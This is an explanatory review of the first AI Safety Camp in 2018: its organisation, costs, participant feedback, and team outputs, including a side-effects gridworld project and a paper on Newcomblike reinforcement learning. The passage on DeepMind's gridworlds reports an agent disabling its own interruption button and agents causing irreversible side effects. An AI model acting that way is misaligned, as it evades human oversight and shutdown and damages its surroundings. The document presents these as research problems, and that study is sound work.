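# The first AI Safety Camp (Gran Canaria, 2018) and its organisers' retrospective

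## What was the first AI Safety Camp, and why was it held?

*The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* is a review of a research camp by two of its organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors. They posted it on 7 June 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk. They also posted it on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. The camp took place on Gran Canaria, one of Spain's Canary Islands, in April 2018. Over ten days, 21 aspiring researchers worked in five teams on AI safety, which is research on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, behave as intended and not cause serious harm. The camp was the first edition of AI Safety Camp (AISC), which later sought funding for an eleventh edition, with Ellen still among the coordinators.

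In this retrospective, Ellen and Linsefors describe how the camp came about, how they formed the teams, how the days went, what the camp cost, what had come of it so far and what they would change. They also seek applicants for a second camp in Prague that October, senior researchers to advise its teams, donors, and people willing to run their own editions. Recruiting gave them a reason to present the camp favourably, though they admit several mistakes and kept a fuller list of lessons in a 14-page internal document. Their opening line places the camp "last month", which suggests that they drafted most of the text in May, a few weeks after the camp ended.

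### A small field with few ways in

Very few people did AI safety research for a living in 2018. *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, the project page of volunteers building an online course of the same name (RAISE), put the whole field at about 100 researchers, a round figure not based on a count. The page's task list dates from January 2018. Funding was also small. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) put the total for 2016 at about $6.6 million.

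The field was also unsettled. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, wrote that it still lacked a general consensus on its research problems. Half a year later, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, still described an "emerging field". So few research agendas had been published that they could compare nearly all of them: two from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and one each from OpenAI, DeepMind, the University of California at Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute. Several of these agendas overlapped on how to get a system to work towards the right goals, whether it would let its designers correct their mistakes, and how it could learn by trial and error without making a fatal error.

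People who wanted to work on such questions had to find their own way, which the RAISE volunteers called "lonely, arduous, long, and uncertain". A newcomer had to learn each concept from the paper in which it first appeared, usually with nobody to answer questions, and might still not produce work good enough to earn a salary. The volunteers were raising support for a course, so they had reason to emphasise the difficulties. Linsefors has since pointed out that MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours all had public reading guides by 2017, and found CHAI's very useful. But reading lists could not give newcomers practice in working on a problem with other people and having someone experienced look at the result.

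A few places offered that. In *AI Summer Fellows Program* (2018), MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on reasoning, announced a free programme near San Francisco with room for 20 to 24 people. It ran from 27 June to 14 July and combined reasoning classes with research practice alongside MIRI's staff. CHAI and MIRI had also advertised an internship, in *CHCAI MIRI research internship in AI safety*, but they called it "somewhat experimental" and wanted self-directed applicants who could propose a problem and already knew enough to start on it. The RAISE course was meant for a much larger audience and was far from ready. In an early funding appeal, *Raising funds to establish a new AI safety charity*, its volunteers reported that nine months of work had produced one prototype lesson, and that a course on the whole of AI safety would take more than five years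 at their current pace.

Employers also reported a shortage of people. For *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 80,000 Hours surveyed 37 leaders of EA and allied organisations, most of them in June 2018. On a scale up to 4, the leaders rated their organisations' shortage of talent at 2.8 and shortage of money at 1.5. Nineteen named machine learning or AI expertise among the movement's greatest needs over the next five years, behind only government and policy experts (23) and operations staff (21). The sample included animal and global poverty charities as well as AI groups, so it is weak evidence about AI safety specifically. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a warning that its use of "talent gaps" had confused readers and that it was more useful to ask which missing skills were limiting progress on each problem.

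That warning applies here because a field can be short of researchers and still have no room for beginners. If the scarce people are the ones who can supervise others, every newcomer increases the demand for their time. The camp's organisers saw the problem this way. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for junior AI safety researchers, conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main constraint was still a lack of senior people to mentor junior ones.

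### How the organisers found each other

The camp began with Linsefors, who wanted other AI safety researchers to work with in a supportive setting. Linsefors had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had studied AI safety online for about a year. In November 2017, Linsefors went to EA Global London, an effective altruism conference. Ellen and Linsefors recall that Linsefors was looking for a "multiplayer solution", one that would also help others in the same position, and that a number of conversations in the corridors led to a rough plan to rent a venue, invite people, and try to do research together.

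Tom McGrath, a mathematics doctoral student at Imperial College London, overheard Linsefors describing the idea at an open office hour held by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and wanted to take it further. Ellen, who managed operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands and helped to run RAISE, joined soon after and set up a Facebook group and a form for registering interest. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the group and came to the first organisers' call. Schoots had a master's degree in pure mathematics, worked as a data scientist and belonged to the RAISE study group. Kristoffersson had led a project of 30 software engineers at Ericsson and done contract work for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford.

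The core team was complete within a week. McGrath took charge of preparing the teams, Ellen of meetings and logistics, and Schoots of interviews and the programme, while Kristoffersson became what they called the international connector. All were volunteers who lived in different countries and worked through video calls and group chats. They made a point of deciding quickly what to do next and who would do it, so that half the group would not sit through long, unproductive discussions.

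Most of the organisers were in a similar position to the people they hoped to help. McGrath was about to start an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute, Linsefors hoped to work on AI safety full time soon, and Schoots was moving towards the field from an ordinary job. They knew first-hand what newcomers lacked, but they did not have the experience of senior researchers, so they had to design a camp that needed very little of it.

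### The proposal

They published that design at the start of February 2018 in *AI Safety Research Camp* (McGrath, Ellen, Linsefors and colleagues, 2018), which set out four aims. They wanted to start people on concrete research that could lead to published papers, ease the shortage of experts by using the experts' time efficiently, and create a clear path from being "interested/concerned" to being an active researcher. They also wanted to test a new way of building up any research field that is short of people, with places such as China in mind, where they saw a strong need and no existing AI safety research community.

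Projects could fall under four topics: agent foundations, machine learning safety, policy and strategy, and human values. Agent foundations is the mathematics of how an idealised agent should reason and decide. Machine learning safety deals with the kinds of systems engineers were already training.

About 20 researchers would work in teams of three to five on projects the participants proposed. They would spend five to ten hours a week on these online for several months, with a weekly meeting to keep up momentum, and finish with two weeks of full-time work in one place. The organisers thought people could explore a topic remotely in their spare time, but that finishing research took constant conversation, which only works face to face. A fixed fortnight was also easier to schedule than an open-ended commitment, and much cheaper than a master's degree or a doctorate for someone unsure whether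 research suited them.

Each team would have an adviser, an experienced researcher who would comment on the work without supervising it. At the start, the adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours helping to identify the promising parts of the team's plan and its flaws. At the end, the adviser would review the team's draft, much as a journal reviewer does. Informal enquiries had suggested that busy researchers would agree to this much but would be reluctant to make a continuing commitment.

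Unlike a summer school, the camp had no teachers, as Ellen and Linsefors stress. Each team was supposed to have the necessary knowledge among its members, though not every member needed research experience or every relevant fact. A separate summer school on AI alignment was due in Prague that August for people who wanted lectures. The organisers wanted participants who were already convinced that AI safety mattered. They regarded winning over researchers from neighbouring fields as a different project that would mix badly with this one.

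With so little supervision, the choice of project mattered a great deal, and the organisers named it as one of the main points where the camp could fail. They expected most projects to be tractable, so that a team could make progress in a short time, and close to current work, for instance by taking up a question from the "future work" section of a recent paper. They also expected most projects to allow several people to work at once, say by each testing a different solution to the same problem.

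Their model was DeepMind's paper "AI Safety Gridworlds". A gridworld is a simulated grid, here at most ten squares by ten, in which an agent moves one square at a time and collects a numerical reward. Leike and colleagues built a set of these worlds to illustrate eight safety problems, and gave each world a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured how well it did what the designers actually wanted. In one world, the shortest route to the goal crosses a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer route over a button. An agent that only maximises reward will press the button, but a safe agent should leave it alone. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning agents, and both did poorly on the hidden scores in problems of this sort. Because the code was public, the worlds were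 small, and the open problem was clear, each member of a team could try a different fix. The proposal includes an imagined success story in which a team tests approaches to interruption, builds a new gridworld with tips from a DeepMind engineer, and gets a paper into a workshop at a major machine learning conference.

The organisers admitted that these criteria favour incremental research over new approaches. They thought this was hard to avoid, and acceptable because the camp was partly meant to produce researchers, who could do riskier work later, and because the open questions in published safety papers were varied and interesting enough. The first reason seems stronger. Researchers had not agreed on what the field's problems were, so a project that took its question from a recent paper also inherited an assumption about what mattered, which a team of beginners was badly placed to judge.

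The proposal also contains something that many new programmes leave out, a set of numerical expectations with dates:

- By the end of the camp, three of the five groups would have initial results and a first draft that their advisers found promising.
- Within six months of the camp, there would be three or more draft papers that the research community considered promising.
- Within one year, three or more participants would have obtained funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy.

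An outsider can check the last of these fairly easily. The other two depend on who is asked, since "promising" has no agreed meaning and the organisers did not say who would speak for the research community. The careers target was low, at three people out of about 20, and did not account for participants who were already on their way into the field, so a camp could meet it without changing anyone's career plans.

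### From pilot to full camp

The organisers wrote those expectations for their first idea, a camp in July 2018 in Berlin or the United Kingdom, which never took place in that form. Then someone in the Facebook group suggested Las Palmas, on Gran Canaria, which was cheap and pleasant and had people there who could arrange a venue. The organisers decided to hold a small pilot there from 12 to 22 April to test the format, and to keep the full camp for July or August. They reserved a flat that slept 12 for the pilot.

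By the February deadline 32 people had applied, and Ellen and Linsefors describe most of the applications as high quality. The organisers gave up the flat, booked an entire hostel and ran the full camp in April, rather than picking the best dozen applicants and keeping to the plan. As a result, they lost three months of planning time. In the retrospective they say that the pressure made them concentrate on essentials, but also that they were "chasing the clock" throughout. They rushed out documents, and they count spending too little time comparing venues among their costly mistakes.

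The participants also had less time than planned. The plan for July had allowed several months of online work and two weeks together, but the 21 people who came to Gran Canaria had roughly six weeks of preparation and ten days together. The camp ran at full size on a pilot's schedule, and nobody had tested the format beforehand.

The pilot became more ambitious as its guest list grew, and Ellen and Linsefors write that they "implicitly worked towards" the outcomes they had expected of the main camp. They list only two of the three, leaving out the drafts due on the last day. They still expect three promising papers, but no longer within six months. Only the expectation about careers keeps its date, and it was the one they could already report as met.

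## How were the teams formed and the ten days spent, and what did the organisers want to change?

The organisers invited all 32 applicants to an interview call. Schoots led the interviews with help from Markus Salmela, and the organisers accepted 25 people, four of whom could not come. The later AI Safety Camp statistics, which cover every edition, give slightly different figures for this one (31 applicants, 27 acceptances and 20 people at the camp), with no explanation for the difference.

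The organisers accepted applicants on the condition that they find a research team. Each person listed the topics they wanted to work on, and the organisers then held a series of calls in which people formed five teams around the most popular ones. The proposal had planned for advisers to review the project ideas before people split into groups, but the choice of topics depended mostly on popularity. Popularity among newcomers is a poor guide to which topics a small team can make progress on in ten days.

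Some of the organisers also chose a team to join. In its list of research outputs, AI Safety Camp puts Linsefors on one Gran Canaria team, and McGrath and Karol Kubicki, who had done most of the work of finding the venue, on another.

### Six weeks of preparation

Applications closed on 12 February and the camp began on 12 April. Roughly six weeks of that time were set aside for preparation, which left little more than two weeks for interviews, acceptances and forming teams.

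During the preparation period, team members talked on calls, over Slack and, where they could, in person. The main purpose was to finish the reading so that nobody would have to study papers on the island. Beyond that, each team decided what to do. Some divided up the reading. Others wrote research proposals and got comments from senior researchers, including Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans. Ellen and Linsefors do not mention holding teams to the weekly hours and meetings in the proposal.

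### The programme

The ten days ran over eleven calendar days, counting arrival and departure:

| Day | Programme |
|---|---|
| 1 | Arrival, starting ceremony |
| 2–3 | Team research |
| 4 | Presentations of research ideas, half day off |
| 5 | Team debugging, research ducking in pairs, team research |
| 6 | Hamming circles across teams, team research, research ducking in pairs |
| 7 | Day off |
| 8 | Team research |
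| 9 | Team research, a participant's talk on AlphaZero, career circle |
| 10 | Team research, research presentations, closing ceremony |
| 11 | Feedback form, departure |

The organisers thought of the ten days as three phases: day 1 to day 4, day 4 to day 7, and day 7 to the end. They intended the work to build up and then ease off, so that teams could push hard without burning out. The timetable lists team research on seven days, but only the second, third and eighth were devoted entirely to it.

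The sessions with unfamiliar names on days 5 and 6 were meant to get teams unstuck. Research ducking is named after a programmers' trick of explaining a baffling bug aloud to a rubber duck, which often helps them see the mistake. *How to Play a Support Role in Research Conversations* describes the version with a human partner, who asks for examples, repeats back what they have understood and points out gaps, but holds off on proposing solutions. A partner who interrupts with a known theorem may replace a half-formed idea with a tidier one that misses what was interesting about it.

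A Hamming circle is a small group whose members take turns getting help with their most important problem. The Center for Applied Rationality used these circles at its workshops, and *Appendix: How to run a successful Hamming circle* explains how to run one. Four people is ideal. Each person gets at least 20 minutes of the others' full attention and should spend no more than about five of those minutes explaining the background. The others focus on finding out what the problem really is, since stubborn problems often have causes that nobody has noticed. With breaks, a circle of four takes a little over two hours. At the camp, the circles mixed people from different teams, so each person had listeners who had not spent days on the same project.

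Two experienced mentors from the same centre's workshops, Ben Sancetta and Anne Wissemann, were there to help with problems in the teams or between people, and to check that everyone was happy. Wissemann also looked after supplies. People got on so well that the pair held only a handful of one-to-one talks, though some participants liked having someone to complain to who would not take it badly. This is weak evidence that a camp can do without such mentors, because they are most useful when a team falls out far from home and the organisers are busy with their own research.

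Participants filled the gaps in the programme themselves, using a blackboard in the dining room to announce morning yoga, beach walks, a mountain hike, dinners out and the talk on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Ellen and Linsefors strongly recommend this because it lets participants add whatever the organisers have forgotten.

### What it cost

The camp cost €11,572. Nearly all the funding came from four donors: the Centre for Effective Altruism gave €2,961, MIRI €3,223, Greg Colbourn €3,430, and Lotta and Claes Linsefors €4,000. AI Safety Camp's itemised accounts also list €50 from Kubicki and €41 from McGrath, which brings the total income to €13,705. Most of the surplus, €2,129, went to the Prague camp.

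The venue cost €6,932, about 60% of the spending. Prepaid meals cost €2,336, reimbursed plane tickets €1,400, purchases on the island €866 and software €41. These rounded figures add up to €3 more than the stated total. McGrath's gift exactly matches the software bill, so it may simply reflect something McGrath had paid for.

Divided among 21 participants, the total comes to about €551 each, which is very cheap for ten days of food, lodging and research. However, Ellen and Linsefors say the figure excludes some items the organisers paid for themselves. The €1,400 for flights works out at €67 a head, so many participants presumably paid most or all of their own fare. Most importantly, nobody charged for their time. If each of the five core organisers worked five hours a week from December to April, that would be about 500 hours, which even at €20 an hour would have nearly doubled the cost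 of the camp. The €551 is therefore a fair guide to how much money willing volunteers would need to raise per participant, but it greatly understates what the camp would cost with paid staff.

### What the organisers would change

Ellen and Linsefors give most space to how people joined. The organisers accepted applicants on condition that they found a team, which left applicants unsure whether they were coming. Each order of choosing people, teams and topics has a drawback. If organisers accept people first, some may find no topic that suits them. If they form teams first and accept people who fit, applicants must invest in a team before they know whether they have a place. If they fix the topics first, they may find nobody with the right skills, and if they let a finished team pick its topic, the members may share no interest. In 2018 the organisers tried "to do everything at the same time",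 which they say worked out okay. They wanted the next camp's process to be smoother and easier to follow, but they did not say which order they would choose, and asked readers for suggestions.

One team of five split into two sub-groups because one of its topics seemed too small for five people, so the organisers advised future camps to limit teams to four. This is only one case, and the topic may have been as much of a problem as the team's size. Still, a low limit makes sense when beginners choose the projects, since they are likely to misjudge how much work a question involves.

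The organisers found it hard to decide when to contact advisers. Many senior researchers were slow to answer emails, presumably because they were busy. If the organisers waited until the teams had topics, the answers might come too late to be useful, but if they wrote earlier, they would bother many people whose speciality turned out to be irrelevant. They had no time to work out a strategy, and the teams had to approach advisers themselves. Their suggested remedy was to start earlier, which the Prague organisers had already done.

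This fell far short of the camp proposal's plan to give every team an adviser, which mattered because advisers were the main safeguard against badly chosen projects. Ellen and Linsefors report that some teams got comments on their research proposals, but mention no reviews of drafts. At least two of the three advisers they name already had a link to the organisers. Krakovna had commented on the camp proposal before it came out, and McGrath had arranged an internship with Evans. The organisers were right that senior people would give a few hours, but underestimated the work of matching them to teams.

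A few participants found the sessions on days 5 and 6 surprisingly useful, but the sessions were held during the day, when teams wanted to work on their research. Ellen and Linsefors suggest making Hamming circles and research ducking optional and moving them to the evening. The Center for Applied Rationality had long held its circles on the next-to-last evening of a workshop, so that people would know each other well enough to be frank.

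After months of rushing, most of the original organisers were exhausted and had no intention of leading another camp soon, so they handed over to others. Wissemann and Jessica Cooper, who had been on one of the Gran Canaria teams, helped to organise the Prague camp, and Ellen stayed on as an adviser. Handing over is a sensible way for a volunteer programme to survive, but it means that much of what one group learns has to reach the next through conversations and documents.

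### The second camp as a test

The Prague camp kept the first camp's basic format. After about seven weeks of online preparation, 27 participants in ten teams met from 4 to 14 October 2018 at Loutí, a rural venue outside the city. The camp cost €14,762, or €547 per participant. According to a comment under *Human Aligned AI Summer School*, a write-up of that August's summer school, the camp would differ from the school in having a lot of time for independent research, little structured programme and no talks by senior researchers.

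Participants at both camps rated them on a scale of 1 to 5, and AI Safety Camp has published the averages:

| | Gran Canaria (20 forms) | Prague (21 forms) |
|---|---|---|
| Application process | 3.85 | 4.57 |
| Topic generation | 4.17 | 3.19 |
| Team formation | 3.39 | 3.95 |
| Preparation period | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| Research at the camp | 4.50 | 4.48 |
| Accommodation | 3.70 | 4.67 |
| Food | 3.30 | 4.62 |
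| Camp as a whole | 4.75 | 4.76 |

There is also a document with the spread of scores and the written comments for the Prague camp. AI Safety Camp did not label it with the camp's name, but participants mention Loutí and the journey to Prague, and the averages match.

The Gran Canaria scores support the organisers' account of what had gone wrong. Of the items on this list, participants rated only food lower than team formation. The team formation score rose in Prague, but with about 20 answers from each camp, some of the differences will be due to chance. The Prague document allows a rough check. If individual scores varied as much in Gran Canaria as they did in Prague, the rise in team formation is about 1.7 standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference between two such groups), which could well be luck. The fall in topic generation is about 2.7 standard errors, which is less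 likely to be luck. The gains in food and accommodation are larger still. Six people who went to Prague did not fill in the form, and if they were less happy than the rest, the Prague averages are somewhat too high.

The second group of organisers clearly did better on the things that more planning time can fix, made some progress on forming teams, and did worse on finding topics, which the retrospective had not listed as a problem. Participants' comments suggest why the topics fell short. One complained that many proposals described an interesting area without saying what the team would try to find out, and wanted every group to write down a research question before anyone chose a team. Another asked for more depth and concreteness before the vote. A third ended up in a team of people whose preferences had not matched anyone else's and who shared no idea to work on. Prague also needed twice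 as many topics as Gran Canaria. Many of the Gran Canaria participants were already junior researchers and may have arrived with better-formed questions.

The Prague participants agreed with the retrospective on team size. When asked for the ideal number, 14 of 20 said four, five said three and one said three and a half. One of them gave a reason that Ellen and Linsefors had not, which was that a team of four can carry on if a member drops out. The organisers had accepted 37 people, and ten of them never came. Participants described one teammate who did not arrive, another who lost interest and a team that effectively lost half its members. With 27 people in ten teams, the average team had fewer than three members, so the organisers may have overcorrected.

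The preparation period scored poorly at both camps. Ten of the 21 Prague respondents thought it was not intense enough, and two thought it too intense. People asked for regular calls, small compulsory deliverables, someone clearly in charge of each team, and a check-in with the organisers every week or two. One person said it was unclear who was responsible for getting the team moving. Others were glad to be left alone, but the weekly meetings in the proposal would have given the rest much of what they wanted.

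Starting earlier did not get every team an adviser, and help from advisers remained uneven. One Prague team received surprisingly detailed feedback from three advisers. Elsewhere, one participant wanted to be told whom to contact, another found especially few people to ask about AI strategy, and a third had expected after the interview to get more support from senior researchers than the camp provided.

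Participants also disagreed about whether ten days was the right length. Of the 17 who answered a question about diminishing returns, seven noticed little or no decline, some of whom said they became more productive as the camp went on. Most of the others felt a dip at some point between the second and seventh days, and a few recovered from it. One participant worked very well for two days but, after the first round of presentations, felt the job was finished and got little done. Another called the deadlines very useful.

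## What did the teams work on, and what became of their research?

Ellen and Linsefors name four of the five teams: bounded rationality, irrationality, Gridworld and Safe AF. Every team wrote a short summary of its work and plans, but the retrospective itself gives each team only a line or two. AI Safety Camp's list of research outputs has three entries for Gran Canaria, and the only teams from that camp that appear in it are Gridworld and Safe AF.

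The bounded rationality team won funding from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to continue its work. Ellen and Linsefors do not describe the project, but bounded rationality usually means making decisions with limited time, information or computing power. They say only that the irrationality team was the team of five that split in two. The two names are similar enough in meaning that they could refer to the same team, in which case two teams are unnamed instead of one.

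### The Gridworld team

This team worked on side effects, one of the eight safety problems in DeepMind's gridworlds paper. Leike and colleagues explain the problem with a robot that has to move a box and has a vase in its path. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, breaking the vase doesn't reduce that reward. Writing a separate penalty for each kind of harm, such as breaking the vase, scratching the furniture or bumping into people, takes a lot of work and will always miss something. A general tendency to avoid unnecessary changes, especially ones that are hard to reverse, would be much more useful.

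Their test world for this is based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for every step, and a box stands in its way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down and cannot move it back, but on a slightly longer route it pushes the box to the right and can still undo the move. The hidden score subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Both of the agents that Leike and colleagues tested learned to collect the reward and ignored whether they could move the box back, as expected, since the box had no effect on the reward they could observe.

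The open question was how to penalise side effects in general, since showing the agent the hidden score would fix only this one world. Most proposals at the time compared the world after the agent had acted with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This can go wrong when the agent is supposed to prevent a bad outcome, because it then has a reason not to do its job, or to do it and afterwards put things back as they would have been. Leike and colleagues suggested comparing with the starting state instead, or discouraging irreversible actions, but thought both ideas needed more research.

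The camp proposal had recommended this kind of question to teams, and there was also room for more test environments. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), introducing the paper on DeepMind's website, counted nine environments. Only one was built for side effects, which is too few to tell whether a method generalises.

The team was Jessica Cooper, Karol Kubicki, Gavin Leech and Tom McGrath. By June 2018 they had written a blog post and were preparing to submit their code to DeepMind's public collection of safety gridworlds. The project appears in the output list as software titled "Preventing Side-effects in Gridworlds". Ellen and Linsefors do not say which methods the team tried or how well they worked, and the list does not show whether DeepMind accepted the code.

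According to the list, Victoria Krakovna included the project in a collection of AI safety resources, and a paper at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, cited it. The citation is the more independent sign of interest, because Krakovna co-wrote the gridworlds paper and had given feedback to teams at the camp.

### The Safe AF team

James Bell, Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse made up the Safe AF team. The organisers don't explain the team's name in their retrospective. In June 2018 the four were writing a paper, which appeared at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences, and was selected for a spotlight presentation. They thank the camp's funders and organisers in the paper, along with the Foundational Research Institute, so the work was clearly connected with the camp.

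In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied a gap in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent is trained by trial and error to gain a numerical reward. The standard theory assumes that what happens next depends on the current situation and the agent's action. In the paper, what happens next can also depend directly on the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

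Their main example is a cautious self-driving car. A company wants to find out how its cars should drive, so it has each car choose at random every day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style a car has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. On careful days the cars have fewer accidents but somewhat longer journeys, and careful driving is better on balance.

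The company then puts a large number of always-careful cars on the road. Other drivers learn that these cars never take risks, so they cut in front of them and refuse to give way. Journeys take much longer than they did in the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but it could not measure the effect of being known to drive carefully every day. Bell and colleagues cite reports that people already bully timid self-driving cars in this way. They see something similar in recommendation systems, when people avoid clicking on a cat video because they expect the system to show them nothing else.

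Game theory covers some of these situations, but it normally assumes that the other players choose their best response. Real drivers may respond irrationally, especially to unlikely events such as crashes. The paper therefore allows the environment to react to the policy in any way, though most of the results require that a small change in the policy has only a small effect.

#### Newcomb's problem

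"Newcomblike" in the title refers to a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You are offered two boxes, one with $1,000 visible inside and one that is opaque. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Someone who can predict your policy has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they expected you to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Since the contents are already fixed, taking both gets you an extra $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box. But people who predictably take only the opaque box find $1,000,000 in it.

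Bell and colleagues use smaller numbers and let the agent choose at random. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. One-boxing pays 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it pays 10p on average. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 + 10p. Two-boxing is therefore always better by 5. The average reward of the whole policy weights each action by how often the agent takes it:

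p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

This is highest when p is 1, that is, when the agent always takes one box.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The paper is about value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner starts by taking one box 90% of the time, its estimates move towards 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so it begins to take both boxes more often. As it does, the reward for each action falls, but two-boxing stays ahead by 5. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and getting 5, half of what it would get by always taking one. Careful driving is like two-boxing because it is the better choice on any particular day, but always choosing it makes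 every day worse.

Bell and colleagues use ratifiability, a concept from philosophical decision theory, to describe the policies such learners can settle on. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes is among the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. They prove that if a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, provided that the learner keeps trying every action, its estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and in the long run it almost always picks the action with the highest estimate.

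If a learner settled on a policy that regularly took an inferior action, the environment would settle too, because it responds to the policy, and the learner's estimates would become accurate. The learner would then switch to an action with a higher estimated reward, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so such a learner can never settle on the best policy.

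Continued exploration matters because, if the learner stops trying some actions, the paper's result guarantees only that the actions it still takes give equal rewards. Always taking one box meets this condition trivially, since it involves only one action. A learner could therefore settle on the best policy without ever finding out what reward two-boxing gives, but this is not a reliable way to find that policy.

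Even when the best policy is ratifiable, a learner may not reach it. In one of the paper's examples, the agent plays against an opponent that uses the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing *b* is ratifiable, because a player who switched alone would get nothing, but it yields only half as much as always choosing *a*. The theorem describes what these learners do, while philosophers still disagree about whether a rational agent ought to follow ratifiable policies.

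#### Death in Damascus

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to the policy, but a learner may still fail to find one. They illustrate this with another puzzle, published by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1976, in which Death will come for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death can predict your policy and has already decided to go to the city where he expects to find you.

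Surviving has a reward of 10 and dying has a reward of 0. If you stay in Damascus with probability d, the average reward is 10(1 − d) for staying and 10d for fleeing. The more likely you are to stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. The two rewards are equal only when d is one half, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

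Epsilon-greedy learners, a common type, give nearly all the probability to the action with the highest estimate and use the small remainder to explore. Such a learner could settle only on choosing Damascus and Aleppo with equal probability, which it can't do because it always gives one city most of the probability. While it mostly chooses Damascus, its few trips to Aleppo go well, so it switches to Aleppo, and it later switches back for the same reason.

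A policy's average reward in this problem is 20d(1 − d), so a learner that explores 1% of the time earns about 0.2 on average, while flipping the coin earns 5. Spending half its days in each city over the long run does not help the learner, because Death responds to each day's policy.

Softmax learners do better here. They give every action some probability, with more for actions with higher estimates, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly they favour the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues simulated a version of the problem in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5, so the right policy is to go there two thirds of the time. They tried many rates of lowering the temperature, with at least 20,000 runs for each. The learner reliably found the right mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough.

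But slow cooling does not always work. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time. A softmax learner that comes close to this mixture tends to move away from it, and they prove that the learner will almost surely never settle.

A learner whose policy keeps changing may still spend a steady share of its time on each action. For learners that end up strongly favouring one action at a time, the paper proves that all actions with a lasting share must give the same reward when the agent always chooses that action. Damascus and Aleppo meet this condition, since always staying and always fleeing both end in death.

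#### What the paper leaves open

Some of the claims about learners that never settle are conjectures, mainly about a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores -10, against an opponent who chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. An agent that has mostly played rock finds that paper scores best, then moves from paper to scissors, and from scissors back to rock. In five simulated runs of an epsilon-greedy learner, these swings kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues believe that the share of each action such a learner plays never becomes steady, and that a slowly cooling softmax learner never settles on a policy in this game, but they could not prove either claim.

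The results also cover only simple learners that estimate the value of each action without building a model of their environment. The paper does not analyse policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, and its results on shares of time apply only to problems with a single situation. Its examples are deliberately extreme, and Bell and colleagues expect most real problems to be only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of what happens around a self-driving car depends on what it does, not on its reputation.

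They also don't offer a learner that avoids these failures. They mention one promising direction, estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In Newcomb's problem, such a learner would compare different values of 5 + 5p and find that one-boxing is best. It was still unclear whether this would be practical for larger problems.

### Three promising papers in six months

The camp proposal had expected the teams to produce at least three draft papers that the research community considered promising within six months, by 22 October 2018. In June, Ellen and Linsefors wrote that it was too soon to tell but that three papers looked plausible, since one was in preparation and another team had funding. Under the EA Forum copy of the retrospective, a reader congratulated the organisers on exceeding their goals, and the reply agreed that the summary should perhaps have mentioned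 this. For the papers, the congratulations were premature, because only one of the five teams was writing one.

The output list does not include the other papers. Besides the NeurIPS paper and the gridworld software, its only entry for Gran Canaria is "Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power", a blog post by Justin Shovelain, Michael Aird and possibly others. It is listed as a personal post, and Shovelain estimated that about a quarter of the work on it was done as part of the camp.

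The organisers name seven papers from the various camps in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a much later funding appeal on Manifund. Only the NeurIPS paper came from Gran Canaria, even though the organisers had good reason to mention any others they knew of.

According to the output list, the one paper was first published in December 2020, more than two and a half years after the camp. It reached the conference a year later.

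The camp probably missed its target, though the list may be incomplete because it depends on people adding their own work. The proposal also asked for promising drafts, not publications. The Safe AF team may well have had one by October 2018, and other teams may have shared drafts that they never finished. But for the camp to have met its target, at least two promising drafts must be missing from both the list and the organisers' later appeal.

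Eight of the Prague camp's ten teams have entries in the record, compared with two of the five from Gran Canaria. One Prague team presented a paper at an AI safety workshop in 2019, within a year of its camp, which is close to the success story in the proposal. The Prague organisers may have been better at collecting results, so the difference in entries is weak evidence that their teams were more productive.

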